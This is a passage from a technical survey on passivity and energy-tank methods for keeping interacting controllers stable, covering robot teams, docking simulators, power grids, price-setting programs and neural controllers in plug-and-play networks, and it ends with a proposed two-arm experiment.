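Teams of mobile robots add the problem of links that appear and disappear. If the software connects two robots with a 10 N/m virtual spring that is already stretched by 1 m, it adds 5 J of stored energy at once. Giordano and colleagues (2013), in *A Passivity-Based Decentralized Strategy for Generalized Connectivity Maintenance*, let robots form and drop links at any time, as long as the group as a whole stays connected. They measure connectedness by $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links. $\lambda_2$ is zero when the group has split. Each robot moves down the slope of a virtual energy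 function that depends on $\lambda_2$ and also includes formation control and collision avoidance.

A force that follows such a slope exactly can only return energy that the function has stored. A robot that has to estimate $\lambda_2$ from local information applies a slightly different force, which can do net work. A tank can supply the energy for that work and stop the work when it runs out. Giordano and colleagues tested their strategy on four real quadrotors, and in simulation on a mix of flying and ground robots. The robots ran a control law the researchers had designed, not separately trained policies.

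*Two-Layer-Based Multiarms Bilateral Teleoperation Architecture* (Minelli, Piccinelli et al., 2023) uses one shared tank for several arms. The system can combine teleoperated and autonomous robots, and its passivity layer accounts for communication delays. Sharing a tank keeps the total energy budget fixed as arms join, but it lets arms affect each other even if they never touch, because one wasteful policy can use up energy that another needs to finish its task. Reserving a minimum amount of energy for each arm would prevent this but bring back some of the budget's growth with the number of arms, $N$.

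Sharing a tank over a slow link can also let computers use more energy than the tank holds. If two computers both read a level of 3 J and each uses 3 J before the other's message arrives, together they have used 6 J. Dividing the energy into packets avoids this because each joule is then assigned to only one computer at a time.

### Hardware connected to simulations

Engineers test satellite docking on the ground with hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real equipment interacts with a simulation. They attach a real docking mechanism to a robot, and a computer calculates how a free-floating satellite would move under the measured contact force. The robot reproduces this motion with a lag, so the real contact and the simulated one exchange different amounts of energy.

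*Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator* (2013) uses a passivity observer to add up the difference. In one test, the robot added about 6 mJ during a single contact. The largest velocity error occurred during a dead zone of about 100 ms, which the paper attributes to controller delay, nonlinear effects and inertia. *Modeling, Stability Analysis, and Testing of a Hybrid Docking Simulator* (2014) proposes running the observer in real time and using its output to adjust virtual damping. The observer also checks how realistic the test is, because a real docking would not generate that energy.

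Both docking tests have a mechanical port, but a power hardware-in-the-loop test has an electrical one, where an amplifier connects real equipment to a simulated grid. *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Model Matching* (2025) designs the interface in advance to make this connection stable. It models the amplifier, includes a delay in the simulation and calculates a fixed linear interface that keeps the response within set limits at frequencies up to 1 kHz. It compares this interface with a common one whose filter must balance accuracy against the range of grids with which it stays stable. An energy account could work at the same port, since voltage times current is real power, but it would need samples fast enough to follow the electrical signals.

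The same problem occurs without hardware when two simulations exchange data at intervals. Suppose one program applies 10 N to an object in the other and predicts that it will move 1.8 mm before the next exchange, but it moves 2 mm. The first program records 18 mJ sent and the second records 20 mJ received, so the connection has created 2 mJ. At 100 such exchanges per second, it adds 0.2 W. An observer could detect this by comparing the two records.

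### Choosing signals in an electrical network

In electrical grids, engineers often check passivity in advance. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) describes two equivalent tests for a linear device. One searches for a storage function by solving a matrix inequality. The other requires the device's frequency response $G$ to satisfy

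$$G(j\omega)+G(j\omega)^{\mathsf H}\succeq0$$

at every frequency $\omega$, which means that the device never gives out net power over a cycle. Either test needs a model of the device, so neither suits an opaque policy.

The result of a passivity test also depends on the signals chosen for the port. A network of resistors, inductors and capacitors is passive when its port consists of voltage and current. *Passivity-Based Decentralized Criteria for Small-Signal Stability of Power Systems with Converter-Interfaced Generation* (2021) shows that the same network is not passive when the port pairs changes in active and reactive power with changes in phase angle and voltage. For a linear system to be passive, the matrix $D+D^\top$, which describes its instantaneous response, must have no negative eigenvalue. With these signals, the two diagonal entries of that matrix are equal in size and opposite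 in sign, so one eigenvalue is negative whenever the network carries power. Unlike the product of voltage and current, the product of these signals is not the power flowing through the network.

Real power can also be the wrong quantity to monitor. *Power-Controlled Hamiltonian Systems* (2018) studies loads that draw constant power. At 100 V, a 1,000 W load draws 10 A. If the voltage drops to 90 V, the load draws 11.1 A, which tends to pull the voltage down further. An ordinary passivity observer would record a steady intake of 1,000 W and never intervene, even while the load destabilised the grid. The grid's generators would supply the energy for the resulting oscillation.

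The paper therefore uses shifted passivity, which measures signals as deviations from a chosen operating point. Here the voltage deviates by −10 V and the current by +1.1 A. Their product is −11, so the load is active in this sense, although it consumes real power throughout. The paper gives conditions under which the rest of the circuit still makes the operating point stable. A wrapper using shifted passivity must know the operating point and update it whenever the grid settles at a new one.

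### When the energy is only a number

Many automated controllers exchange prices, set-points or software commands, whose products are not physical power. A designer can still choose an "energy" for them. Suppose a program adjusts an electricity price $p$ according to how far demand $d$ is from its target. Let $\Delta p$ and $\Delta d$ be the deviations from their normal values, with $\dot p=a\,\Delta d$. The storage function $V=\Delta p^2/(2a)$ gives

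$$\dot V=\Delta p\,\Delta d.$$

The price-setting program is therefore lossless, like a spring. If customers' controllers buy less as the price rises, with $\Delta d=-c\,\Delta p$, they act as a damper and the price returns to normal. If they buy more because they expect a further rise, with $\Delta d=+c\,\Delta p$, the price deviation grows exponentially, even though the price-setting program is still passive.

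With physical contact, the laws of mechanics make the two sides' terms cancel. Between programs, the designers have to arrange this themselves. If the two sides satisfy $\dot V_1\le s_1$ and $\dot V_2\le s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the chosen rates of energy supply, the proof requires

$$s_1+s_2\le0$$

for every pair of signals they can exchange. The partner must therefore have a property that matches the designer's choice. *Dissipativity-Based Data-Driven Decentralized Control of Interconnected Systems* (2025) makes this explicit by choosing the supply rates so that each local system meets its own condition and the whole network meets the stability condition. Its method works from noisy data without models of the systems, but it assumes that they are linear.

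A tank could enforce the property on the customers' side. If it lets the sum of $\Delta p\,\Delta d$ rise by at most $B$, the storage function $V$ can never exceed $V(0)+B$, which limits the price deviation. But both programs must use the same normal price and demand, because the two products don't cancel if each program uses its own estimates. The partner's owner also has to agree to install the tank, whereas a wrapped robot can interact with a passive object without any such agreement.

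Some commands do not fit this scheme. An instruction to delete a file or open a valve has no natural size, and its effect depends on the file or valve. A designer can assign each command a weight and cap the total weight the controller may use, but this only limits how many commands it can issue and does not guarantee anything about their consequences.

### Learned controllers in a network

A bound on signal size avoids the need to define an energy. The $\ell_2$ gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, where a signal's size is the square root of its summed squares. If two systems in a loop have gains of 0.8 and 0.9, a signal keeps at most 72% of its size on each trip around the loop, so it dies out. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) uses such a gain condition for networks whose subsystems can join and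 leave. The subsystems are already stable, and neural controllers improve their performance. The controllers' mathematical form enforces the required gain whatever weights training produces.

This comes close to a guarantee for learned controllers that interact during operation, but it is not a wrapper, because the designer has to build every controller in the prescribed form and can't apply the method to a finished policy from another team. A low gain also limits how strongly each controller can react, which could rule out a stiff grip or a fast correction.

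No known experiment has connected two independently trained policies, each with its own energy wrapper. Tests of wrapped policies used one policy at a time, and multi-robot tests used controllers designed to work together. In a first experiment, two arms running policies from different teams could carry one object, in separate runs with neither wrapper, one wrapper and both wrappers on. The experiment should record the energy that passes between the tanks, any oscillation of the object, and how often a cut-off on one arm leads to a failure or a cut-off on the other. Repeating the runs with a delayed link would test the assumption most likely to fail on ordinary networks.
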